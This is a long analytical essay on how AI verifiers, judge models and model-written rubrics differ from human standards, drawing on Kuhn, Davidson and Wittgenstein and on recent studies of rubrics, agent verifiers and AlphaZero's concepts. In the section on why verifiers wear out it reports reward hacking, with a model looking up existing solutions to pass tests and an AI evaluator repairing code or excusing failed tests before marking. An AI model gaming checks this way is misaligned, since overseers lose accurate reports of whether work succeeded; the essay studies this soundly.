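Scientists can also disagree about what counts as a test. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn describes a dispute between two French chemists, Claude-Louis Berthollet and Joseph Proust. Proust held that the ingredients of a compound always combine in fixed proportions. Berthollet pointed to compounds whose proportions varied, and Proust replied that those were only mixtures. No measurement could settle this, because they disagreed about which substances to measure. After chemists accepted John Dalton's atomic theory, they used fixed proportions to decide whether something was a compound. A claim that experiments were supposed to test had become a rule of testing, as Wittgenstein described.

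Kuhn thought that in such cases words like "element" and "compound" come to attach to nature in different ways, and he called the theories on either side "incommensurable". He also described a milder kind of disagreement, in which scientists generally agree that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad, simple and fruitful, but weigh these virtues differently. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves, his system was simpler than Ptolemy's in some respects, but it was no more accurate and it conflicted with the physics of the day. Two astronomers could agree on all of that and still choose different systems.

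*Communication and Conversion in Wittgenstein's 'On Certainty'* (Buckhalter, 2013) draws a parallel between Kuhn and Wittgenstein, who both thought that people turn to persuasion when they have no more reasons to give. This would be a danger with an AI verifier, since a model that writes well might persuade people to accept its standard without giving them a reason to.

### Three ways in which verifiers can differ

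These cases suggest that two verifiers can differ in their factual beliefs, in the weight they give to kinds of evidence they both accept, or in their concepts. Each would cause the chief pharmacist a different problem.

Suppose a verifier fails every ibuprofen summary that doesn't say what time of day to take it, because it believes the drug causes more bleeding when taken at night. A human reviewer can read the verdict and follow the steps behind it. She doubts only that the verdict is justified, and she can look for studies that compare morning and evening doses. If the belief were a hinge, one the verifier treats as beyond doubt, the verifier would explain away any studies that contradicted it, as the Azande did with their oracle's failures. The reviewer could still use those studies to make up her own mind.

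A difference in how they weigh evidence is harder to resolve. Both she and the verifier might accept clinical trials and reports of single cases as evidence, but the verifier might let three alarming cases outweigh a large trial. If it lists its weights, the method is readable and followable, but she may see no reason to prefer those weights to her own. She can't learn from a study of warfarin how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. If the verifier reports only a total, she can't tell what the total means, so the method is no longer readable. Researchers have measured differences of this kind between AI and human judges.

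When a verifier's concepts differ from those of the person checking it, that person can't read its method from the start. The pharmacist doesn't know what it means for a summary to fall into category 17. She also can't fully follow the method, because she can't confirm that the verifier was right to put the summary there. She might still be able to justify using the method if summaries in that category had often led to harm.

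None of these differences affects whether the check is repeatable, because a program with fixed settings gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same input, whatever assumptions are built into it.

### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that talk of radically different systems of concepts made no sense. His argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) runs roughly as follows:

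1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, their languages cannot be translated into each other.
2. To recognise others as having beliefs and a language, we must work out what they believe and what their sentences mean, and we can't do either without the other.
3. All we have to start from is which sentences they accept as true, and when.
4. We can get from there to an interpretation only by assuming that they are right about most things, as we see them.
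5. So anyone whom we manage to interpret will turn out to agree with us about most things.
6. We have no way to recognise a conceptual scheme without translating it.

Therefore we could never have grounds for saying that somebody else's concepts or beliefs were wholly unlike ours.

Davidson explains the second premise with a sailing example. A ketch and a yawl are similar boats with their masts in slightly different places. If a ketch sails by and your friend admires "that handsome yawl", your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word differently. You reach this conclusion by assuming your friend sees roughly what you see. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thinks we have to make it, because we can't identify any mistake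 until we have matched most of a speaker's sentences with conditions we believe hold.

The sixth premise is meant to rule out a scheme that is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson argues that we don't understand truth in a language apart from translation. We know that the English sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state its condition in our own words, which means translating it.

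Davidson also considers a chain of translators. We can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were *translating*. If they told us so, we would wonder whether we had understood them. The same question arises if one AI model explains another model's standard to us and we can't check the explanation.

Evans-Pritchard's work fits the argument well. He and the Azande agreed about termites, granaries, shade and illness, so he could say exactly where they disagreed.

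### Replies to Davidson

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that things may exist that we could never recognise. Some people will never be able to understand general relativity, and there may be truths that none of us could ever understand. If Nagel is right, Davidson has shown only that we could not identify a radically alien verifier as a believer. That would not help the chief pharmacist, who would still have a device that produces scores for no reason she can discover.

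Richard Grandy replied in 1973 that charity requires too much agreement. He thought an interpreter should look for beliefs that make sense given the speaker's situation, even if many are false. Davidson allows for errors we can explain, so the two positions are fairly close, but Grandy's is more compatible with widespread disagreement.

Davidson's argument is about speakers, so it may not apply to every verifier. The hospital's scoring model accepts no sentences as true and may have no beliefs at all. If it has none, the argument doesn't show that its categories must resemble ours. The argument is more relevant to a language model that acts as a judge and discusses its verdicts in English, because people already interpret such a model as Davidson describes.

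Partial failures of translation are the most relevant cases here, though Davidson says least about them. He accepts that one language may have a simple term that matches no term in another, and that we can make sense of this gap because we can translate most of what surrounds it. Category 17 would be such a gap, so his argument does not rule out the cases that premise 2 needs. He adds only that when others differ from us, no evidence can force us to say that their concepts differ instead of their beliefs. For example, a judge model that fails clear summaries for "lack of clarity" might be wrong about them or might use "clarity" to mean something else. The three kinds of difference therefore have no sharp boundaries between them. The pharmacist can still check which interpretation better fits the model's other verdicts.

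Agreement on most matters also doesn't guarantee agreement on the important ones. A verifier could share the pharmacist's views on anatomy, arithmetic and the names of ten thousand drugs, and differ only about how to weigh the case reports that decide a verdict. We can easily imagine a mostly familiar verifier with a few strange standards, even though Davidson's argument makes a wholly alien one hard to conceive of.

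### What a hinge would be in an AI system

One proposal is that a model's hinges are the beliefs built into its architecture, the fixed form of its calculation. Its other beliefs would lie in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Take a network that looks at photographs of two children and estimates whether they are siblings. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the photographs written as lists of numbers, the network might calculate

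$$y = \sigma(v_1^\top A\, v_2 + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and training sets the table of numbers $A$ and the number $b$. Good training data would teach this network that if Ann is Ben's sibling then Ben is Ann's, so that swapping the photographs makes no difference. Enough misleading data could teach it the opposite. A second network uses $U + U^\top$ in place of $A$, where $U$ is another table and $U^\top$ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. The sum is symmetrical whatever numbers $U$ contains, so no training data could make the order of the photographs matter.

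The second network's "belief" is like a hinge because every estimate depends on it and no example can overturn it. But an engineer can read it off the formula and change it in a minute, which nobody can do with a person's belief that the Earth is old. A language model's architecture also settles very little of this kind. For example, it requires the input to be a sequence of pieces of text from a set list, but it settles nothing about the age of the Earth or the safety of ibuprofen.

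Most of what a language model takes for granted must therefore be in its parameters. Wittgenstein's hinges differ from other beliefs in the role they play, so testing how a model responds to evidence would be a better way to find its hinges than searching its parameters. If the pharmacist shows a judge model a series of good trials that contradict one of its assumptions, the model may change its verdicts. If it instead finds a new fault in every trial, the assumption is working as a hinge.

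Training can also produce something like a hinge, because when an automatic check supplies the reward, nothing the model writes during training can count as evidence against the check. In the experiment with twelve-digit answers, the verifier checked only the last two digits, so any answer that ended in the right two digits counted as correct during training. People outside the process could see the mistake, but they might have missed it if an AI had written the check in terms they couldn't read.

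### Does a model mean what we mean?

Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that a proof from a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. Their argument adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. A model learns from a finite number of examples, which always fit more than one rule. For example, "quus" gives the same results as addition until the total passes some enormous number that nobody has reached, so a model that had learned quus would match our answers on every sum we had ever checked. Another model might add correctly except on line 1,389 of a proof. A good record therefore makes it only very probable that the model means what we mean, and Tanswell and Berg think mathematics requires more than that.

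One objection is that people learn from a finite number of examples too. Tanswell and Berg answer that people have similar bodies and cultures, and that long experience shows they rarely form deviant concepts and are easily corrected when they do. They compare a language model to an alien intelligence that shares none of this. They also point out that mathematicians rely on shared habits when they check one another's work. A referee may look mainly at the overall idea, trusting the author to get the routine parts right. A mistake in a model's proof could be anywhere, including in lines that no competent mathematician would get wrong.

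Tanswell and Berg say there is good reason to think that models really do behave in deviant ways, and insist that they are not raising a general sceptical doubt. Much of their evidence comes from systems of 2023 and 2024, some of which could prove that √2 is irrational but went wrong on √3. That evidence is now out of date, because a system that could not adapt a textbook argument from √2 to √3 could not have written the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI produced in Lean in November 2026.

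When a model writes a proof in a formal language, the kernel checks each step against definitions that do not depend on what the model "means", so nobody has to trust the model to continue a pattern as we would. A judge model's verdicts are not checked this way. When it calls a summary "clear" or a source "reliable", the verdict depends on how the model uses that word. Deviant concepts are therefore a more serious worry for models that act as verifiers than for models that write formal proofs.

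### Learning from human text

Language models learn from what people have written, which is a reason to expect them to share our system of belief. Wittgenstein observed that a child who hears that someone climbed a mountain long ago absorbs the assumption that the mountain existed then, without learning it as a separate fact. A model trained on millions of such stories should pick up the same assumption, because it would predict the next sentence badly if it treated mountains as things that come and go overnight. Nearly everything in print depends on our hinges, even though they are rarely stated. Davidson's argument also supports this expectation, since people can talk with a model about almost anything, and that would be hard if it didn't at least speak as though it agreed with them on most things.

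*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) rejects this inference. It argues that a language model learns how words follow one another and forms no beliefs about the world. The paper divides human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing values, and argues that a model does something different at each stage even when it reaches the same answer. For example, people hear "say that again and see what happens" as a threat because of the speaker's voice and face, but a model given only a transcript may treat the words as neutral.

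The part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case that rests on how models work is weak. The fact that a model chooses each word from a set of probabilities doesn't show that nothing in it represents the world, any more than a description of nerve cells firing shows that people have no beliefs. Their claims about behaviour are better because evidence could show them to be false. They admit that recent models are better at recognising sarcasm, though they cite a review that finds models still unreliable when a conversation depends on cultural subtleties.

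A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Wittgenstein thought that following a rule is a custom that people learn by taking part in it and being corrected by others. The chief pharmacist learned what counts as "serious bleeding" partly by seeing patients and being corrected by senior colleagues, and much of what she learned that way was never written down. A model could have read every textbook definition of the term and still apply it differently from her in an unusual case that the textbooks don't cover, because she would rely on what she had seen on the wards.

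Models also no longer learn only from text. Training with rewards gives them a kind of practice, which may bring them closer to our standards when the rewards reflect what people care about. But a model that has made millions of attempts to satisfy an automatic check has practised something no human community does. If it later writes checks for other models, it may carry over habits of judgement from that practice, and it will describe those habits in the English it learned from us.

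## Marking criteria written by language models, compared with human judgement

When a language model writes a rubric in ordinary English, people can compare it with the criteria they would have chosen. They can also mark the same answers as the model and see where the verdicts differ. A difference may mean that one side made a mistake, that the two weigh criteria differently, or that the model relies on assumptions people don't share.

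### From a task to a reward

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system that writes a rubric without needing any human marks to learn from. Suppose the hospital wants a rubric for summaries of the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen. Rubricon would work as follows:

1. A strong model writes five sample summaries and a weaker model writes three.
2. A model reads the task and the five strong summaries and drafts five rubrics. Each criterion is a sentence that a summary either passes or fails, with a weight of 5 (critical), 3 (major) or 1 (minor).
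3. A second model, the verifier, marks all eight summaries against every criterion, three times over. For each criterion, the system subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. If these are 30% and 80%, the difference is 0.5. The draft with the highest average difference wins.
4. The system fills gaps. It borrows criteria from the losing drafts and checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the task. It also has a model write some deliberately bad summaries, and others meant to satisfy the whole rubric. When a reviewing model finds faults or omissions in these, they become new criteria.
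5. The system deletes any criterion with a difference below −0.10, meaning that the weaker model passes it noticeably more often. It also deletes criteria that an evasive answer could pass.

The verifier can then mark new summaries. It sees one summary and one criterion at a time, without the original task. If $v_k$ is 1 when the summary passes criterion $k$ and 0 when it fails, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the score is

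$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A rubric for a summary might have three criteria: it warns of bleeding (5 points), names a safer painkiller (3) and says when to repeat the blood test (1). A summary that meets the first and last criteria scores 6/9, or 0.67. In training, this score is the reward, so if a summary scores 0.67 in a group averaging 0.5, the model becomes more likely to write summaries like it.

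Across five benchmarks, scores from Rubricon's rubrics agreed with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival automatic method's scores did. A small model trained on Rubricon's rubrics for medical questions also performed 4.5% better than one trained on the strongest rival's. Both comparisons are with other machine-written rubrics, so they don't show that Rubricon's are as good as an expert's.

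A pharmacist could read every line of such a rubric, but the system may have kept a line for a reason she would not give. It keeps a criterion largely because stronger models pass it more often than weaker ones. That is usually a sensible sign of quality, but it can mislead. For example, stronger models might leave out the dose more often because they write for expert readers. They would then pass a criterion requiring the dose less often than weaker models, and the system would delete it, however much the dose mattered to patients.

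A readable rubric can also miss something obvious. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The model-written rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks. To fix this, they have one model look for bad answers that pass and another repair the rubric, over several rounds.

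### Whether a model's own rubrics help it judge

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether a model judges better with a rubric it wrote itself. They trained two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to pick the better of two answers. The test pairs were hard because the worse answer had the more attractive style.

In the first experiment, the base model wrote one rubric for each pair. The researchers measured how much the rubric changed the probability that the trained judge gave to the right choice. Most rubrics barely changed it. For Tulu3, the rubrics that had an effect were more often harmful than helpful.

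The judges might simply have been ignoring the rubrics, so the second experiment compared good rubrics with bad ones. The base model wrote five for each pair, and GPT-5 graded them from 1 to 5. The researchers then took 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2). The judges chose the better answer this often:

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Bad rubric | Good rubric |
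|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 39.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 49.3% | 74.7% |

With 300 pairs, chance could easily explain the difference of a point or two between no rubric and a random one, but not the gaps of 19 and 25 points between bad and good rubrics. However, GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, so one would expect the "good" rubrics to lead to more correct choices. The experiment does show that the judges follow rubrics, including ones that lead them to the wrong answer.

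Kawabata and Sugawara then used this effect to train models to write better rubrics. For each pair, a model wrote 16 rubrics, and they kept the one that pushed the judge furthest towards the right answer and the one that pushed it furthest away. They trained the rubric writer to produce the helpful kind, and the judge to classify a rubric as helpful or not before using it. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. Rubrics from a model four times as large raised Tulu3 to 70.4%.

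In this kind of training, a rubric counts as helpful if it steers the judge well, even if it makes no sense to a person. The procedure could therefore favour a phrase that works for reasons no reader would guess.

### Criteria that nobody asked for

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The paper reports that model-written rubrics often contained "phantom criteria", requirements that the task neither stated nor needed. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then find songs by the artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and Spotify URLs, so an agent could do everything the user wanted and still fail.

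Another problem was that when a single model wrote the rubric and marked the agent's work in one step, it tended to write criteria the agent had already met. The researchers fixed this by having the model write the rubric before they gave it the agent's work.

An unstated criterion isn't always a mistake. *Veritas* (2026), which studies verifiers written by coding agents, gives the example of a refund. Company policy may require the agent to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards, even if the task mentions neither. A hospital's request for a drug summary may not mention kidney function, but the chief pharmacist might welcome it in the rubric. To find out whether a criterion is a phantom, someone has to ask the people who set the task.

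Rosset and colleagues compared their finished verifier with human judges using Cohen's κ, which measures agreement and is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The verifier's κ for whether the agent had succeeded was 0.64 with in-house experts on 140 attempts and 0.58 with outside annotators on 106. The κ between pairs of outside annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

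Other figures in the paper weaken that conclusion. When the outside annotators judged before seeing the verifier's verdict, its κ with them was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. After they read its reasoning, its κ with them rose to 0.63. With 106 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the annotators' 0.57 is about ±0.16, so the study is too small to show either that the verifier is as good as a second person or that it is much worse.

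The annotators changed 34 verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had mistakenly accepted an agent's list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, and then noticed that none of the screenshots showed them. In some of the other cases, a detailed explanation could have persuaded annotators to abandon a correct verdict.

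The verifier failed 35% of the attempts that the annotators passed, even after they had seen its reasoning. It was much stricter than they were, and strictness is partly a matter of taste. Rosset and colleagues decided that if a user asks for a table through Resy and the agent books the same table through OpenTable, most users would count that as a success, though someone collecting Resy points might not.

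### An agent builds a verifier

Rosset and colleagues also tried having an AI agent design the verifier. The lead author had developed the original over three weeks and 32 experiments, and it contained about 2,000 lines of instructions. The researchers deleted those instructions and gave the surrounding code and the general design principles to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The agent had to raise the verifier's κ with the human labels without marking more failed attempts as successful.

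It finished in about a day and levelled off at a κ of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert. The paper describes this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although the ratio of the rounded κ values is nearly 80%.

The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened the wording after individual failures, while the expert had made larger changes. For example, the expert saw that the verifier was failing the agents it was grading for trivial reasons, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, and wrote a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Rules like this produced the biggest gains. When the agent started from the expert's finished version, it improved on it.

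Although the agent had the written principles, it didn't work out how much each kind of fault should matter to a user. This was one trial with one expert, so it is weak evidence of what a current model could do. *Veritas* reports that its AI-written verifiers agreed with a benchmark's official verdicts at 0.79, against 0.73 for the best of seven other set-ups. Those verdicts came from running code, though, which involves less judgement than deciding whether a user would be satisfied.

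The trial also couldn't have revealed whether the agent had a standard of its own. The agent was scored on its agreement with people, so using a criterion that people didn't share would usually have lowered its score.

### How well model markers agree with people

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how reliably language models apply marking criteria, leaving aside how well they write them. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with a model's output, one human-written criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern long coding sessions. Two groups of people independently labelled every case, agreed on 90.4% (κ = 0.81) and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

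The researchers tested 18 models, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures. On research reports, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, while the human labellers averaged 94.5 against the settled verdicts. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the labellers averaged 90.5. With this many cases, the margins of error are at least one point for research and two for coding, so the best models were about as accurate as the labellers.

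That result applies to clear criteria. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences or that nobody could settle from the evidence, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. These made up only about 6% of the criteria, but they are where a difference in outlook would be most likely to show.

The models mostly made two kinds of mistake: accepting partial evidence as enough, and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. One criterion required an assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused, saying it had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The model judge passed this response because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the human verdict was a fail because the assistant had revealed one of its hidden instructions.

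If language models shared a way of judging that differed from ours, we would expect them to make the same mistakes. Among three leading models, the overlap in mistakes averaged 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the mistakes that two models share as a fraction of all the mistakes either makes, this is more than chance, since independent errors at the models' error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The models therefore tend to make some of the same mistakes, but most of their mistakes are not shared. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding and more permissive about research, so strictness varied even within a single model.

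Agreement was much lower when the marking required more judgement. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose solutions to open research problems. A judge model marked each proposal out of 10 for its fit to the problem, specificity, novelty and feasibility. For 60 proposals, the researchers compared its marks with those of human evaluators who used the same rubric. The marks differed by 0.75 points on average, but their correlation was only 0.34.

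Both figures can be true because the proposals probably had similar marks. The two models that wrote them averaged 3.3 and 3.9 out of 10 in the main study. A marker who gave every proposal 3.5 would also have been close on average, without telling good proposals from bad.

Sixty items are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.55, so the judge almost certainly does better than chance, but it could be nearly useless or moderately good. The study's three evaluators each marked a different 20 proposals, so we don't know how well they would have agreed with one another. If two scientists' marks for novelty also correlated at about 0.34, the judge would agree with a scientist about as well as another scientist would. In Rosset and colleagues' study, where people marked the same work, two people's rubric scores correlated at 0.62 and the verifier's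 correlated with theirs at 0.61.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Agreement figures compare verdicts, and two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. To examine this, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru et al., 2025) compared six language models' judgements of the reliability of news sources with ratings from two expert organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and with the judgements of non-experts. In one part of the study, the models and the non-experts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content from the news site and justifying their verdicts.

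The models' ratings largely matched the experts'. But Loru and colleagues concluded that the models relied on word associations and patterns from their training, whereas people reason about the context. They also found political asymmetries in the ratings and argued that the models tend to confuse how a text is written with whether it is true.

The political asymmetries could be errors or a difference in how the criteria are weighted, depending on whether the experts' ratings are fair. The claim about the grounds for a model's verdict is harder to establish, because the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. People also judge newspapers by reputation and tone, often without checking any stories. A more direct test would replace a site's stories with false ones but keep its professional style. A judge that relied on style would still call the site reliable.

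A judge that relies on style can agree with experts for a long time, because careful writers usually also check their facts. In the hospital, such a judge would do well until somebody gave it a polished, well-referenced summary with the wrong dose. The chief pharmacist can therefore rely on a high agreement rate more for summaries like those in the test than for other kinds.

### Why a verifier wears out

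*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that researchers measure agreement on verifiers that no model has yet trained against. Training against a verifier changes the answers a model produces, so an agreement rate measured beforehand may no longer hold.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains how a verifier can stop being useful as a model improves. At first, the model earns more reward mainly by getting better at the task. As it becomes more capable, it also finds answers that the verifier accepts but people wouldn't. The verifier can also stop being useful simply because nearly every answer passes, so the rewards no longer distinguish good answers from better ones.

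The team saw the first problem in coding tasks where tests supplied the reward. It had already removed the obvious ways to cheat, such as project histories that contained the future fix, but the model still went looking for the existing solution in 4.32% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts, so the reward favoured looking up the answer.

The team then added a monitor that reads the record of the model's actions and penalises known shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using such a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures depend on the monitor's list of shortcuts, so an attempt that passed using one it didn't recognise would count as an honest pass. For that reason, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts after each stretch of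 training to look for new tricks, and the team adds those that recur to the list.

Revising the instructions doesn't always improve a verifier. For larger programming projects, the team used an AI evaluator and revised its instructions several times. With early versions, the evaluator often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired the code before marking it or excused failed tests. With the fourth version, it picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9% with the first. The fifth version added longer lists of rules and prohibitions, and the figure fell to 59.6%.

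Frequent rewriting also makes a verifier harder for people to follow. Someone who studied the monitor's list last month studied a different method from the one now in use. A pass in March and a pass in June may mean different things, and a good record up to March is weaker evidence about the June version. Repeating a check is difficult unless somebody has kept the old version. The reason for each new rule may lie in thousands of attempts that only an AI reviewer has read.

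People can still understand the verifier, because they can read in each entry on the monitor's list what to look for, why it is a risk and what to do about it. The hospital could keep every version, require a note on each change, and run each new version on the same fifty summaries to see which verdicts had changed, but this would take staff time, which was already in short supply.

### Errors, weights and beliefs

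The Eventbrite rubric, the judge that overlooked the revealed rule, and the annotator who credited the UPS services were all wrong. Anyone who set those tasks would agree when shown the errors, and a clearer instruction or a second look would fix them.

Disagreements about strictness are different, because more facts may not settle them. A user who cares about booking through Resy and one who only wants a table can agree on everything that happened and still give different verdicts. Marks for novelty probably vary for similar reasons. These disagreements are about how much each consideration matters, and people can often change a model's priorities by asking. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require that each coding criterion be explicitly and completely met, one model's score rose by 11.8 points and another's fell by 9.2.

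None of the studies shows a model judging from a different system of belief. Such a judge would explain away contrary evidence, as the Azande explained away their oracle's failures. Loru and colleagues come closest, with models that relied on style, but people take that shortcut too, and it doesn't require a different system of belief. The studies also weren't designed to find such a judge. They mostly measured agreement with people, and none repeatedly gave a judge evidence against one of its assumptions to see whether its verdicts changed.

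The more immediate problem for the chief pharmacist is that she may misread a rubric she thinks she understands. Suppose one criterion is "explains how serious the interaction is". She takes this to mean that a doctor reading the summary would know whether to stop the drug, but the judge might pass any summary that contains the word "serious". She would discover this by giving the judge a few summaries that use the word but explain nothing, not by rereading the rubric.

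## Standards that rest on concepts people do not have

The chess program AlphaZero evaluates positions by a standard that was never put into words. People therefore cannot start by reading it, as a pharmacist can with a rubric written in English, even if she might misread the rubric. Researchers have tried to work out what AlphaZero's standard contains and to teach parts of it to some of the world's best players.

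### How AlphaZero judges a position

Earlier chess programs used standards that people could read. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, scored a position using features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety. The basic score was the weighted sum $\phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features for position $s$ and $w$ is the list of their weights. A player who disagreed with a score could point to the feature or weight they thought was wrong.

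Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules of the game. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, together with a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. The network starts with random parameters, so its first estimates are worthless. It improves in three steps, which repeat:

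1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, concentrating on those that the network rates highly, and arrives at improved move probabilities $\pi$.
2. When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p,$$

where $p$ stands for the network's own move probabilities. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) The first term is small when $v$ was a good forecast of the result, and the second when the network's first guesses were close to what the search found.

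In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it depended much more on judging each position well.

AlphaZero's evaluation is a standard at the fourth degree of authorship, where the AI forms the concepts itself. People's rules define a win, but nobody specified what makes an unfinished position good. Players can still read a value of 0.4 as a forecast of about the same average result as winning 70% of such games and losing the rest, but they can't tell which features of the position led to it. The hospital's score of 0.83 could be read in the same limited way, as a forecast of harm.

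Many of AlphaZero's distinctions are familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although it had never been shown a human game or rewarded for human-like play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program of grandmaster strength. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". A simpler possible explanation is that the deeper layers no longer represent concepts the network has already used, much as a person adding up a bill forgets each price after adding it to the total.

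### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started from positions where two late versions of the program chose different moves as best, since such positions were likely to involve something difficult.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Each position along a line also produces activations, the numbers that the network calculates internally. The researchers looked for a list of numbers $c$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

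$$c^\top a_t^+ \ge c^\top a_t^-$$

at every move $t$, where $a_t^+$ are the activations along the preferred line and $a_t^-$ those along a rejected one. In other words, $c$ picks out something that the preferred line has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

This produced many candidates, including known concepts and ones that applied to a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, which had to disagree with the final version about most positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested whether it improved on the others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked novelty by trying to rebuild each $c$ from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept a concept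 only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters, current and former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried four puzzles per concept, next saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

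| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 (roughly, how far chance might move the average). But their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence that the gain wasn't luck is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

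The study also had no comparison group. The players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, in which case AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped them as much. The researchers made this kind of comparison only for the student network, which improved much less when trained on random positions. They accept that such priming may explain part of the grandmasters' gain, though they think such strong players are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

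One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough to justify White's queen sacrifice several moves later, which would otherwise lose.

Any chess player can follow this explanation, but it covers one plan, not the concept. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying, and that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn it, they learned to apply part of AlphaZero's standard without being able to state it. The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that could be taught to another network.

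### Ideas people were unlikely to have

A plan can be easy to understand even if hardly anyone would have thought of it. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system to search for such research ideas. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", each a short description of a method or mechanism. One model learned which atoms plausibly go together in a paper, and another learned which combinations existing researchers were in a position to propose, given their publications. The system then ranked every set of three atoms, favouring coherent sets that few researchers were likely to think of.

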